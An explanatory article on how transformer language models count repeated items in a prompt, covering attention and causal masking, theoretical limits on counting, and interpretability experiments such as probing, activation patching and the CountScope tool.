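# How language models count repeated items or words in a context

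## What counting asks of a transformer, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A model asked how many times "apple" appears in a list can give the number directly, or it can first write out a tally by numbering the items or noting partial counts. Direct answers tend to be right for short lists and wrong for long ones. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how long a string of identical items can get before a model loses count, and found a median of 50 items across 205 models.

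A model's reply alone does not show how the model arrived at it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, therefore record or alter the values inside a model while it processes a list. They work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models in these studies are transformers, the network design behind most current language models.

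### From prompt to number

Before a model reads the prompt "apple, apple, apple. How many apples?", software splits it into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A typical split gives ten: "apple" three times, two commas, a full stop, "How", "many", "apples" and a question mark. Splits differ between models. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". This can complicate counting studies, because if a word splits into several tokens or several words merge into one, the number of tokens no longer matches the number of words. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, checked for this and found that ten repeated words took up exactly ten tokens in all five models tested.

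The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in Garcia's *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the running sum at a position is its residual stream. A layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP:

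$$h_i' = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i')$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector at position $i$. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and each head computes a weighted average over the current position and the earlier ones:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

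The vector $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the representation at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on how well position $j$ matches the head's query at position $i$. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt puts a third of its weight on each of the three apples, and their vectors $v_j$ are the same. The average is then the same vector that one apple or thirty would give, so the model needs another mechanism to get a sum from an average.

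The MLP transforms the vector at each position independently. For instance, after attention has copied "two items so far" from an earlier position, the MLP could combine it with "here is another item" and write "three".

The model produces the number at the answer position, the last position before the reply. In the example this is the question mark, but prompts often end with a prefix such as "Total:". The output layer, called the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 152,000 in Qwen3-8B. The model multiplies the final vector by each row to get a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If "3" has the highest score, "3" is the answer. The model therefore has to compute a one-token answer in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Some models need more than one token for a larger number. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*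 (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues examined Qwen 2.5–32B's answer to an eleven-item list one digit at a time, because the model writes the leading "1" first and computes the second digit in another pass.

### Why the order of list and question matters

The sum in the attention formula stops at $j = i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents each position from receiving information from later ones. The vector at the second apple is therefore the same whether the list ends there or continues to ninety, so it can encode that the apple is second but not how many follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that software stores and reuses what attention needs from earlier tokens, since it never changes.

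If a list of apples comes before the question, the model processes every apple without any information about the task, so the vectors at the apples are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for a count or a French translation. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own prompts in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. With this order, the model either keeps a count at the items routinely, or counts afterwards by attending back to them from the question or the answer position. If the question comes first, the item positions can use the instruction.

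Repeating the prompt shows that the mask has practical effects. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven widely used models the whole prompt twice, so that the second copy of the list could draw on the first copy of the question. When the models answered without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly worsened none. The largest reported gain was on a task close to counting, naming the 25th of 50 names, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

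The order of question and list has a less consistent effect when models count short lists. Hasani and colleagues tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on lists of one to nine fruits. When the list repeated a single fruit, Qwen2.5 scored 91.67% and Llama 3 scored 94.44%, whether the question came before or after the list. When no fruit repeated and the question was about one particular fruit, putting the question first raised Qwen2.5's score from 57.71% to 89.13% but lowered Llama 3's from 100% to 78.38%.

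### Variants of the task

"Counting" covers several tasks in this literature, and a result for one need not hold for another.

| Variant | Example | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | "apple, apple, apple": how many apples? | Registering how often one thing recurs |
| Different items | "apple, fig, plum, cherry": how many items? | Treating unlike things as equal units |
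| Target items among distractors | "apple, peach, orange, pear, apple": how many apples? | Counting some items and passing over the rest |
| Records scattered in a long text | An essay with eight short records inserted: how many records? | Finding the items in the first place |

The simplest counting task uses identical items. Each item adds one to the total, but, as Dai and Fan stress, no item records that total. Because count and length rise together, a model or a researcher's measuring tool might track the length of the prompt and appear to track the count. Adding other items, called distractors, allows length to vary independently of the count. When Dai and Fan mixed target items with distractors, direct-answer accuracy in six open-weight models fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled reliably when all items were identical.

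Venkatesh compared three of these variants on lists of ten space-separated words and found that success on one did not predict success on the next. Llama-3.2-1B counted ten different words correctly but answered 8 for ten apples. Qwen2.5-3B got both right, but when a banana replaced the fifth apple and it had to count only the apples, it answered 10 instead of 9.

Other studies each test one variant of the task. Ait Hou and colleagues used 1,300 prompts with bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items, which were common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings. Garcia asked how many cats a passage mentions, with dogs and similar animals as distractors. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid 1 to 20 short records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

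In all four variants, the running count is distinct from the total. The running count is the number of items so far: 1 at the first apple, 2 at the second, 3 at the third. The total is the answer to the question. The two are equal at the last item, but because of the mask, nothing at that position marks it as the last. Shan and colleagues therefore label the vectors at the records by running count and the vector at the answer position by total.

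Counting the letters in a word is a different problem. In "How many p's are in apple?" the model receives "apple" as one token, so no position corresponds to either p, and the model has to rely on what it learned about spelling in training. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on words containing the target letter one, two or three times and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing.

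### Reading the internal state

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's tools into observational ones, which read a model's vectors without changing them, and interventional ones, which change a vector and measure the effect on the output.

A linear probe is an observational tool. The researcher collects vectors $h$ from many prompts whose count $n$ is known, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is as close to $n$ as possible. The researcher then tests whether the formula also predicts the count for prompts left out of the fitting. Venkatesh did this with thirteen prompts of 3 to 15 repeated words, using the vector at the last token. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model that answered 8 for ten apples, the probe's predictions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the count ($R^2 > 0.99$) from the first layer on.

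Such a score may not reflect counting, because each extra word in those thirteen prompts also made the prompt one token longer, and a probe that picked up position would have done just as well. A high $R^2$ does not imply an exact count either. At the records in Shan and colleagues' long texts, a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the running count with an $R^2$ of 0.910, but matching each vector to the count with the nearest average vector gave the right answer only 46% of the time. The probe captures the trend, but vectors for neighbouring counts overlap.

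A probe can also find patterns by chance, because the vectors are so long. Ait Hou and colleagues guarded against this by refitting the probe with shuffled labels. On lists that the models had miscounted, the real probe recovered the true count 85–96% of the time and the shuffled one about 7%. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies probing to physics, notes that a linear probe gives a lower bound on what the network encodes, since it misses anything encoded non-linearly. The most basic limitation is that the model may not use what a probe finds, a point that the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) takes from earlier work by Yonatan Belinkov.

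The logit lens is also observational and needs no fitting. It applies the model's own output layer to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that would score highest if the computation stopped there. When Venkatesh tested Llama-3.2-1B with ten apples, the leading number was 12 at layer 13 of 16 and 8 from layer 14 on. The lens thus shows at which layer the model's final answer emerges. However, it detects only information that already has the form of an output token, so it would miss a count stored in another form. Hasani and colleagues found the lens too noisy for numbers and built a patching tool, CountScope, to replace it.

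### Changing the internal state

Ablation removes part of a computation, usually by setting its values to zero or to their average over many prompts. Hasani and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 model a list followed by a question and zeroed the vectors at the list. This lowered the probability of the correct number by 0.73 on average, compared with 0.03 when they zeroed the question's vectors. The answer therefore depended on the list's vectors. But zeroing them destroys all the information they hold, including that the text is a list of fruit, so the experiment cannot show that the count in particular mattered.

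Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces vectors with others from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To study counting, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt with five apples and saves its vectors. The researcher then runs the model on a destination prompt with three apples, overwrites the vectors at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from 3 towards 5. The test is repeated for other layers and positions. Lists of different lengths do not line up token by token, so Shan and colleagues replaced records with ordinary text of the same length.

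Hasani and colleagues score the outcome with a causal influence score:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(P_{\text{after}}(\tilde r) - P_{\text{before}}(\tilde r)) + (P_{\text{before}}(r') - P_{\text{after}}(r'))\big]$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the number that the hypothesis predicts after the patch, and $r'$ is the model's original answer. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the predicted number completely replaced the original. Swapping the list's vectors between prompts with different counts gave a score of 0.61, and the answer followed the source list's count. Swapping the question's vectors gave 0.02. Both prompts were fruit lists, so this ties the effect to the number of items. The experiment doesn't show whether the list positions already contain a finished count or the answer position adds up the items later, because swapping the whole list would change the answer in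 both cases.

The direction of a patch matters too. Putting vectors from an intact prompt into a corrupted one tests whether they suffice to restore the right answer, while patching the other way tests whether the model needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If apples and commas each carried a full copy of the count, corrupting the apples alone might change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they play no part. Backup components, which take over when others fail, mask effects similarly. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

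Patching can also produce artefacts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often push a model into internal states that ordinary text would not produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that a patch can succeed through a pathway that is normally dormant. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether a component's effect would stay the same if another component also changed. When they tested this on a well-known pair of attention heads in the small model GPT-2, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62%, so the problem may be mild in practice. That result can't be assumed to hold for a counting mechanism, which would need to be tested separately.

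Probing a vector and intervening on it can give opposite impressions. In six open-weight models, Dai and Fan found that a linear readout recovered the count from the last prompt token's vector at every depth they probed. But when they shifted that vector along the readout's direction to indicate a different count, the answer stayed the same at essentially every site. When they instead replaced the entire final-layer vector with one from a prompt with another count, the first token of the answer changed to match. The vector therefore determined the answer, but through components other than the one the probe found.

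## Ways a transformer could count, and what each costs

Attention averages, so it does not by itself preserve the number of identical items. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows this more generally with a list written twice in a row. Every count doubles but every proportion stays the same, so a network that only averages can work out what fraction of the list is apples but not how many apples there are. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves this for strings of digits, showing that the zeros in "10" and "1100" get identical vectors at every layer, and so do the ones.

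Both proofs assume a transformer that has no positional information and lets every position attend to the whole list. Language models have a causal mask and usually positional information, so neither proof shows that they cannot count.

### A reference token turns the count into a share

Suppose a head at the answer position divides its attention equally between $c$ apples and one reference token, such as the special token that opens many prompts. Its output is

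$$a = \frac{1}{c+1}\,r + \frac{c}{c+1}\,v$$

where $r$ is the vector from the reference token and $v$ the vector from an apple. The reference token's share now depends on the count. It is 0.250 for 3 apples and 0.200 for 4, a gap that later layers could easily use. For 30 and 31 apples the shares are 0.0323 and 0.0313. The gap between neighbouring counts is $1/((c+1)(c+2))$, so it shrinks roughly with the square of the count, and rounding eventually removes it. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring shares start to round to the same value at about 180 items. A model could spread the information over several heads, so 180 is not a limit on any real model.

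Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, measured how much a reference token matters. They trained small transformers from scratch to output the running count at every position in a row of 50 identical letters. Models without positional information scored 2%, the score for giving the same number at all 50 positions. Models with rotary embeddings, which Llama and Qwen models use to encode position, also scored 2%. Rotary embeddings change only the attention weights, and reweighting identical vectors leaves their average unchanged. With a start token in front of the row, both kinds of model reached 100%. Pretrained models may well have a reference of this kind, since an earlier study that Chang and Bisk cite found that 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token.

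For lists of mixed items, Chang and Bisk propose that a network could count by building two features. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens so far match the current one, the features equal $1/n$ and $k/n$, and the MLP can learn to divide the second by the first to get $k$. A start token should make the $1/n$ feature easier to build. Adding one raised the accuracy of a one-layer model without positional information from 9.3% to 99.5% on sequences longer than any in training. This result fits the proposal, but it does not show that the trained network computes those two features.

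### The histogram needs a dimension for every word

Yehudai and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can count exactly how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. They do this by constructing two sets of weights that would each work, rather than by training a network.

The first construction is a histogram. Every word in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, so the vector for "apple" has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. For the sequence "apple fig apple apple", one attention head weights all four positions equally, and its output has 0.75 in the apple coordinate and 0.25 in the fig coordinate. A second head copies the last token, which marks the coordinate to read. The MLP has one neuron per coordinate. Each neuron multiplies its coordinate's average by the sequence length, 4, and subtracts a large number unless its coordinate is marked. Only the apple neuron stays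 active, with the value 3.

This requires an embedding dimension $d$ at least as large as the vocabulary size $m$. The single-head version needs twice that, because it stores the average and the copied token side by side. The construction also works for only one sequence length, because the multiplication by 4 is part of the weights. Handling other lengths requires positional information and a way to compute reciprocals.

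Real models do not have a dimension for every word. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions for about 152,000 tokens, so many token vectors have to overlap. Once $m$ is at least $2d$, a classical result called the Welch bound guarantees that some pair of unit vectors has an inner product of at least $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ in size. Suppose a sequence contains $c$ copies of one token in that pair and $n-c$ copies of the other. If the overlap is positive, the histogram then gives at least

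$$c + \frac{n-c}{\sqrt{2d-1}}$$

instead of $c$. For a sequence as long as the embedding dimension, with half its tokens of each kind, Yehudai and colleagues put the error at no less than $0.25\sqrt{n}$. If $d$ stays fixed, the error grows in proportion to the number of distractors. With 4,096 dimensions the guaranteed overlap is about 0.011, so some 45 copies of the worst possible distractor would shift the result by half an item.

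The bound assumes unit vectors, the worst pair of tokens in the vocabulary and a readout that only takes the inner product. It limits this method, not transformers in general. It also doesn't apply to the simplest version of the task, because a list of only apples has no distractors to distort the count.

### A bound for any network of limited sensitivity

Another argument from Yehudai and colleagues does not depend on the method. It concerns a slightly harder task, giving the count of the most frequent token. Compare a list of $n$ copies of token $u$ with a list in which token $v$ replaces half of them. The right answers are $n$ and $n/2$. If the vectors for $u$ and $v$ are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, the two inputs differ by only $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$. Now assume that the network's output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. To get both answers right, it needs

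$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt{n/2}}{\varepsilon}$$

With a smaller $K$, the two outputs are too close together for both to be correct. The error on one of the lists is at least $\tfrac{n}{4} - \tfrac{K\varepsilon}{2}\sqrt{n/2}$, which grows almost in proportion to $n$ for long lists.

The vocabulary enters through $\varepsilon$. Among $m$ vectors of length at most $R$ in $d$ dimensions, some pair lies within $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ of each other, so the required sensitivity is at least

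$$K \ge \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(m^{1/d}-1\right)}{2\sqrt{2}\,R}$$

The task gets harder with a larger vocabulary and easier with a larger dimension, because $m^{1/d}$ rises with the vocabulary size $m$ and falls towards 1 as the dimension $d$ grows. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, it is about 2 in 10 dimensions and 1.07 in 100.

This term barely constrains models of realistic size. For Qwen3-8B's vocabulary and dimension, $m^{1/d}$ is about 1.003, and the formula allows the two closest tokens to be hundreds of times $R$ apart, even though vectors of length $R$ can never be more than $2R$ apart. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ still matters, because it means that counting longer lists exactly needs a network that reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. The proof takes $K$ and $R$ as fixed and known. Nobody has a useful value of $K$ for a deployed model, so the bound doesn't give a specific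 limit on list length.

Another proof, for one-layer transformers, does not depend on sensitivity. It shows that to count the most frequent token, the product of head dimension, number of heads and bits of numerical precision must grow in proportion to the smaller of $m$ and $n$. The size of the MLP makes no difference, because the attention step has already lost the information. Yehudai and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for deeper networks.

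### CountAttend needs sharp attention and a way to invert

The second construction, CountAttend, works for any vocabulary and dimension. The last token attends only to occurrences of the same token, including itself, so if there are 7, each gets a weight of 1/7. One coordinate of the positional embedding is 1 at the last position and 0 everywhere else, so after attention this coordinate is 1/7. The MLP then inverts it to get the count, 7.

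Attention has to be sharp for this to work. Let $J$ be the largest inner product between two different token vectors, and let $T$ be the factor by which the head scales its scores. Each token that does not match still receives up to $e^{-T(1-J)}$ of the weight of one that does. To keep the combined leak from all the others below half an item, it is enough that

$$T \ge \frac{\log(2n)}{1-J}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $J = 0.1$, this gives $T \approx 8.4$. The required $T$ grows slowly, but Yehudai and colleagues suspect that such weights may be hard to reach when training with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

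The inversion is the more demanding step. The construction uses four neurons for each possible count, $4n$ in all, and Yehudai and colleagues state that any MLP with one hidden layer needs at least some fixed fraction of $n$. Their proof has a gap. The output of such an MLP is a curve made of straight pieces, and they argue that it needs a new piece about every three counts, which is true only for small counts. Near 100, the straight line between the points for 97 and 100 misses the true curve by about 0.02, and a single piece can cover every count from 91 to 109 with an error below one half. The number of pieces needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, which means about 100 for a list of 10,000 items. The width still has to grow with the length of the list, but far more slowly than they claim in the lemma.

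The MLP width a transformer needs also depends on the form of the answer. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer with a start token can count perfectly with a single hidden neuron, for any fixed sequence length, if the embedding dimension is at least the vocabulary size. The network scores each possible answer and picks the highest, so it does not have to compute the count as a quantity. A single value, such as the start token's share of attention, is enough to rank the answers correctly. Language models also choose among number tokens by score, so a narrow MLP is not a convincing explanation for why they fail when answering directly. However, the proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, and the shares for large counts are very close together.

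### What small trained transformers learn

Behrens and colleagues also examined which strategies emerge from training. Their networks had one layer, no causal mask and no positional information, and had to output, at each position, how often that position's token occurred in the whole sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The main experiments used sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and the networks learned two strategies.

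In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens with one another, which leaves little computation for the MLP. One trained network with a start token, 45 dimensions and only two hidden neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. The start token's share of attention differed for tokens that occurred once, three times or five times, and the MLP's prediction varied with that share. The network gave matching tokens low attention weights and other tokens high ones, the reverse of the textbook version, but the start token's share still tracked the count.

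Inventory-based counting resembles the histogram. Attention mixes all the tokens, and the MLP stores the whole vocabulary, using at least one hidden neuron per token, to extract the amount of the token being counted. Networks with ordinary softmax attention but no start token needed this strategy. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a feature shared by all tokens keeps its full strength in the average regardless of the count. These networks approached 100% accuracy only when the embedding dimension and the number of hidden neurons both reached about 32. When Behrens and colleagues removed the softmax, one hidden neuron was enough again, even without a start token.

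The two strategies also differ in how well they cope with overlapping vectors. Counts are whole numbers, so a small error is harmless if the result stays closest to the right count. Longer sequences leave less room for error. For inventory-based counting with plain averaging, a formula from Behrens and colleagues requires at least 29 dimensions for 32 tokens and sequences of 10. For sequences of 30, it requires 32 dimensions, one per token, so there is no saving. Sharp softmax attention suppresses the overlap, so the required dimension grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size and is about seven for 32 tokens. The best trained networks came close to this figure.

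That result appears to conflict with a training experiment by Yehudai and colleagues, who expected counting to fail once the vocabulary exceeds the dimension. They trained transformers with two layers and four heads, using dimensions from 8 to 128 and vocabularies from 5 to 150 tokens, and recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80%. That size rose roughly in proportion to the dimension, as they had predicted. But they kept the average count at 10 by making every sequence ten times as long as the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 150 tokens came with sequences of 1,500. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from that of length. Behrens and colleagues held the length at 10 and found accurate networks with far fewer dimensions than vocabulary tokens.

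Yehudai and colleagues did control for length when they tested Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5. They asked the model how often a number occurred in an array, again with an expected count of 10, and averaged the error over 100 arrays for each vocabulary size. The baseline arrays had the same length and expected count but contained only two different numbers. Errors were larger with more varied arrays, so variety had an effect beyond length. The test does not show that overlapping vectors caused this effect, because a varied array also gives the model more kinds of distractor to reject, and no one outside Google can inspect the vectors.

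Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with three layers and three heads on the most-frequent-token task, using sequences of 50 tokens and embedding dimensions of 16, 32 and 64. With only 16 different tokens, a histogram would fit into any of these embeddings, but the trained networks did barely better than a guessing baseline. In another experiment, networks with ordinary learned embeddings failed completely to count tokens that had not appeared in training, because the vectors for those tokens had never been trained. Replacing the learned embeddings with fixed random vectors solved that problem, which suggests that the counting procedure carried over to new tokens.

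### Long repetitive sequences become hard to tell apart

The shrinking gap between fractions like 1/31 and 1/32 is an instance of a more general result. Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token, such as 50 ones and 51 ones. They prove that the final vectors at the last position become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In a long sequence, one more token gets only a small share of the attention, so it barely changes the weighted average. The next layer then starts from two nearly equal vectors, and the same reasoning applies there and in every later layer. When the difference falls below the precision of the number format, the model must give both sequences the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them.

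The theorem assumes that the vectors stay within fixed bounds and that positional information fades to nothing with distance. A model whose positional information does not fade could escape the collapse. Barbero and colleagues give an example in which attention scores alternate between high and low, starting high in one sequence and low in the other, and the resulting attention patterns stay different at any length. The theorem shows that collapse eventually happens, but not at what length.

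To find the length at which the vectors become too similar to tell apart, they measured the vectors of Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. When prompts asked how many ones were in a row of ones, adding one more digit to a row of about 50 changed the vector by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly. In a similar test in which the model had to copy a row of ones, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. An unbroken row of digits is thus a particularly hard case, and lists with commas between their items may remain distinguishable at greater lengths.

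The median list length that Dai and Fan's 205 models could handle was also fifty, but the two figures are unrelated, since theirs comes from the answers of many models and the other from the internal vectors of a single model on one type of prompt. When Barbero and colleagues tested answers, Gemini 1.5 made larger errors on longer sequences, and when it had to count or add up ones it gave 100 far more often than any other number. They take this as a sign of rough estimation. It is weak evidence for collapse, because a model could favor round numbers even if its inputs remained distinguishable internally. Later studies of newer models examine more directly whether large counts become harder to distinguish internally.

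### Counting further than in training

A transformer may count correctly at every length it was trained on and still fail on longer ones. Chang and Bisk trained transformers of up to four layers on rows of at most 50 identical letters, then tested them at positions 51 to 100. At the start, they also trained the networks to recite the numbers from 1 to 100. With a start token or a suitable positional scheme, the networks scored 100% on counts up to 50 and 0% on larger ones, even though they had learned that 51 follows 50.

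Chang and Bisk then started each row with a number from which the network had to continue counting, so after 20, the first letter is 21 and the next is 22. Training could now include answers up to 100, even though no row had more than 50 letters. All the four-layer networks again scored 100% within the training range. Beyond it, the results depended heavily on how the network encoded position and, for some encoding schemes, on the random starting weights.

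| Positional scheme (four layers) | Accuracy on rows of 51–100, best of five runs | Median of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 39.2% |
| Sinusoidal | 48.6% | 36.7% |
| Learned absolute | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| Scalar (a single coordinate) | 83.8% | 30.7% |
| Rotary | 98.9% | 96.6% |

Rotary embeddings did well at twice the training length, but accuracy fell on longer rows. When tested on rows of up to 200, accuracy was 22.1% after training on rows of up to 50, and 11.4% after training on rows of up to 25. Chang and Bisk know of no general procedure that would explain the good result at twice the training length. Rotary embeddings were also the weakest of the five schemes when a four-layer network had to keep separate counts of ten different tokens in longer sequences, with 52.5% against 98% or more for the others. Chang and Bisk suspect that the scheme's built-in bias toward nearby tokens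 makes it hard to give equal weight to matching tokens at all distances.

Practice with larger counts of a different item helped a great deal. Networks that had practised counting one letter up to 100 and another only up to 50 were tested on counts of the second letter beyond 50. Their accuracy reached 100% with rotary embeddings and about 70% or more with every other scheme. A language model that has often seen long lists of one kind might therefore cope with long lists of another. The experiments are difficult to apply to a deployed model because its training text contains an unknown mixture of lists and counts. They show that a limit can come from training rather than from the architecture, but not where it lies for any particular model.

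Older recurrent networks did not have this difficulty. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single internal state, so it can repeat the same "add one" step as often as necessary. A simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a variant with a more elaborate memory, both scored 100% on rows of 51 to 100 letters with one layer. One-layer versions of Mamba and RWKV, newer recurrent designs whose simpler state updates allow parallel training, scored only 7.8% and 29.4%.

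A transformer processes all positions at once, and one position can use a result computed at another only in a later layer. A counter that added one at each item and passed the total to the next would therefore need at least one layer per item. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it could not count 100 items this way. If it holds a running count at the hundredth item, it must combine many earlier items at once.

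## The running count at item positions

A transformer has enough layers to pass a total from one item to the next in a short list. Hasani and colleagues mainly examined Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, on lists of at most nine items. They looked for a running count at the items and tested whether the model's answer depends on it.

### What would qualify as a running count

Finding the number 3 at the third apple does not show that the model is counting. Let $c_i$ be the number held at the $i$-th item. In the strict sense, a model keeps a running count if $c_i$ is the number of items so far, if each value comes from adding one to the value before it,

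$$c_{i+1} = c_i + 1,$$

and if the answer depends on these values.

A running count differs from the alternatives because each item's value is the previous item's value plus one. If a researcher changes the second item's value from 2 to 5, a model that keeps a running count should have 6 at the third item. A model that encodes position would still have 3 there, because the item is still third. Alternatively, the items may hold no numbers. Each would then carry the same marker for "one item", and the model would add up the markers at the answer position.

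The strict rule may be too demanding for a transformer, since attention lets each item draw on all earlier items, not just the previous one. In a looser kind of running count, the model would compute each value from several earlier values.

When Hasani and colleagues erased parts of the prompt by setting their vectors to zero, the answer depended on the list and hardly at all on the question. Erasing the list lowered the probability of the correct number by only 0.07 for lists of two items, but by 0.99 for lists of nine. The model may default to a small number when the list is erased, which would be right for short lists.

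Erasing only the last item's vector lowered the probability by 0.95, more than erasing any other single item's. If all items carried equal markers, erasing the second apple should have lowered it just as much, so the model probably does not just add up markers at the end. The result fits either a running count or a position code, because the last item's position in the list equals the total.

### Reading the number at a single item

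CountScope, the patching tool that Hasani and colleagues built, reads the number at one item. It uses a second, simple prompt that contains one placeholder item and asks how many such items there are. The normal answer is 1. The researcher replaces the placeholder's vectors with those of one item from a real list, say the third apple of nine, and lets the model answer. If the answer changes to 3, the copied vectors contained a 3 in a form the model can use.

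Unlike a linear probe, CountScope needs no fitting, because the model's own layers turn the vectors into a number. Rotary embeddings act only on the attention weights, so a copied vector does not automatically bring its old token position with it, and the number must be in the vector itself rather than come from that position. However, CountScope cannot distinguish "three apples so far" from "third in the list".

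With the question placed before the list, CountScope gave the correct number these average probabilities at each item:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Different items | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The result is very clear for identical items. Hasani and colleagues describe the pattern as slightly weaker for different items, but that seems to understate the difference. From the sixth item on, the most probable reading was 5 at every item. Yet Qwen2.5 was right every time they asked for the total number of items in such lists. If the answer depends on a running count for these lists, the model must keep it somewhere other than the items, and the commas are a good candidate.

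The numbers also appear outside plain lists. In short passages that repeat a word, such as a mock report where the same word follows "Keyword", "Repeat" and "Confirm", CountScope gave the correct number an average probability of 0.81 and each wrong number 0.02. These passages are still quite regular, with a colon before each target word and a full stop after it. Models that read images showed a similar but noisier pattern.

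### Continuing from another list's count

The continued-counting experiment tests the update rule directly. Suppose a source list has five apples and a target list has four. The researcher copies the vectors of the last two source apples over the first two target apples, and the model processes the rest of the target list as usual. The three mechanisms then predict different answers:

| Mechanism | Values at the four target items | Answer |
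|---|---|---|
| Running count | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| Position in the list | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Equal markers, added at the end | None | 4 |

For the position code, the answer depends on whether the model uses the last value or the largest one. For a running count, the general prediction with $k$ copied items is

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k,$$

which gives $5 + 4 - 2 = 7$ here. CountScope supported the prediction at the items. The first item after the copied ones held the source count plus one, and not its own place in the target list.

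The effect on the answer depended heavily on the order of question and list. These are the causal influence scores, on which 1 is a complete effect:

| Items copied | Qwen2.5, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question first | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

With the question first, Qwen2.5 gave the predicted answer an average probability of 0.82 when the researcher copied two items and 1.00 when the researcher copied three. The score is lower in the three-item row because, for some pairs of lists, the predicted answer is the same as the target's own count. This happens, for instance, when the source has only three items and the researcher copies all of them.

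Copying a single item did not move Qwen2.5 to the predicted answer, which got a probability of 0.00. The score of 0.23 comes entirely from a fall in the probability of the original answer. This fits poorly with the claim by Hasani and colleagues that the counter is memoryless, meaning that each step depends only on the most recent value. A memoryless counter should continue from one copied item as readily as from two. The looser kind of running count, in which each value draws on several earlier ones, fits better.

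When the question came last in Qwen2.5, the predicted answer and the original answer each had a probability of about 0.10 after copying the vectors for two items. The copied vectors disturbed the answer but didn't move it to the predicted number. Qwen2.5 counts identical items equally well in both orders, so with the question last it probably gets the total in some other way, or at least not by simply continuing from the items it has just processed.

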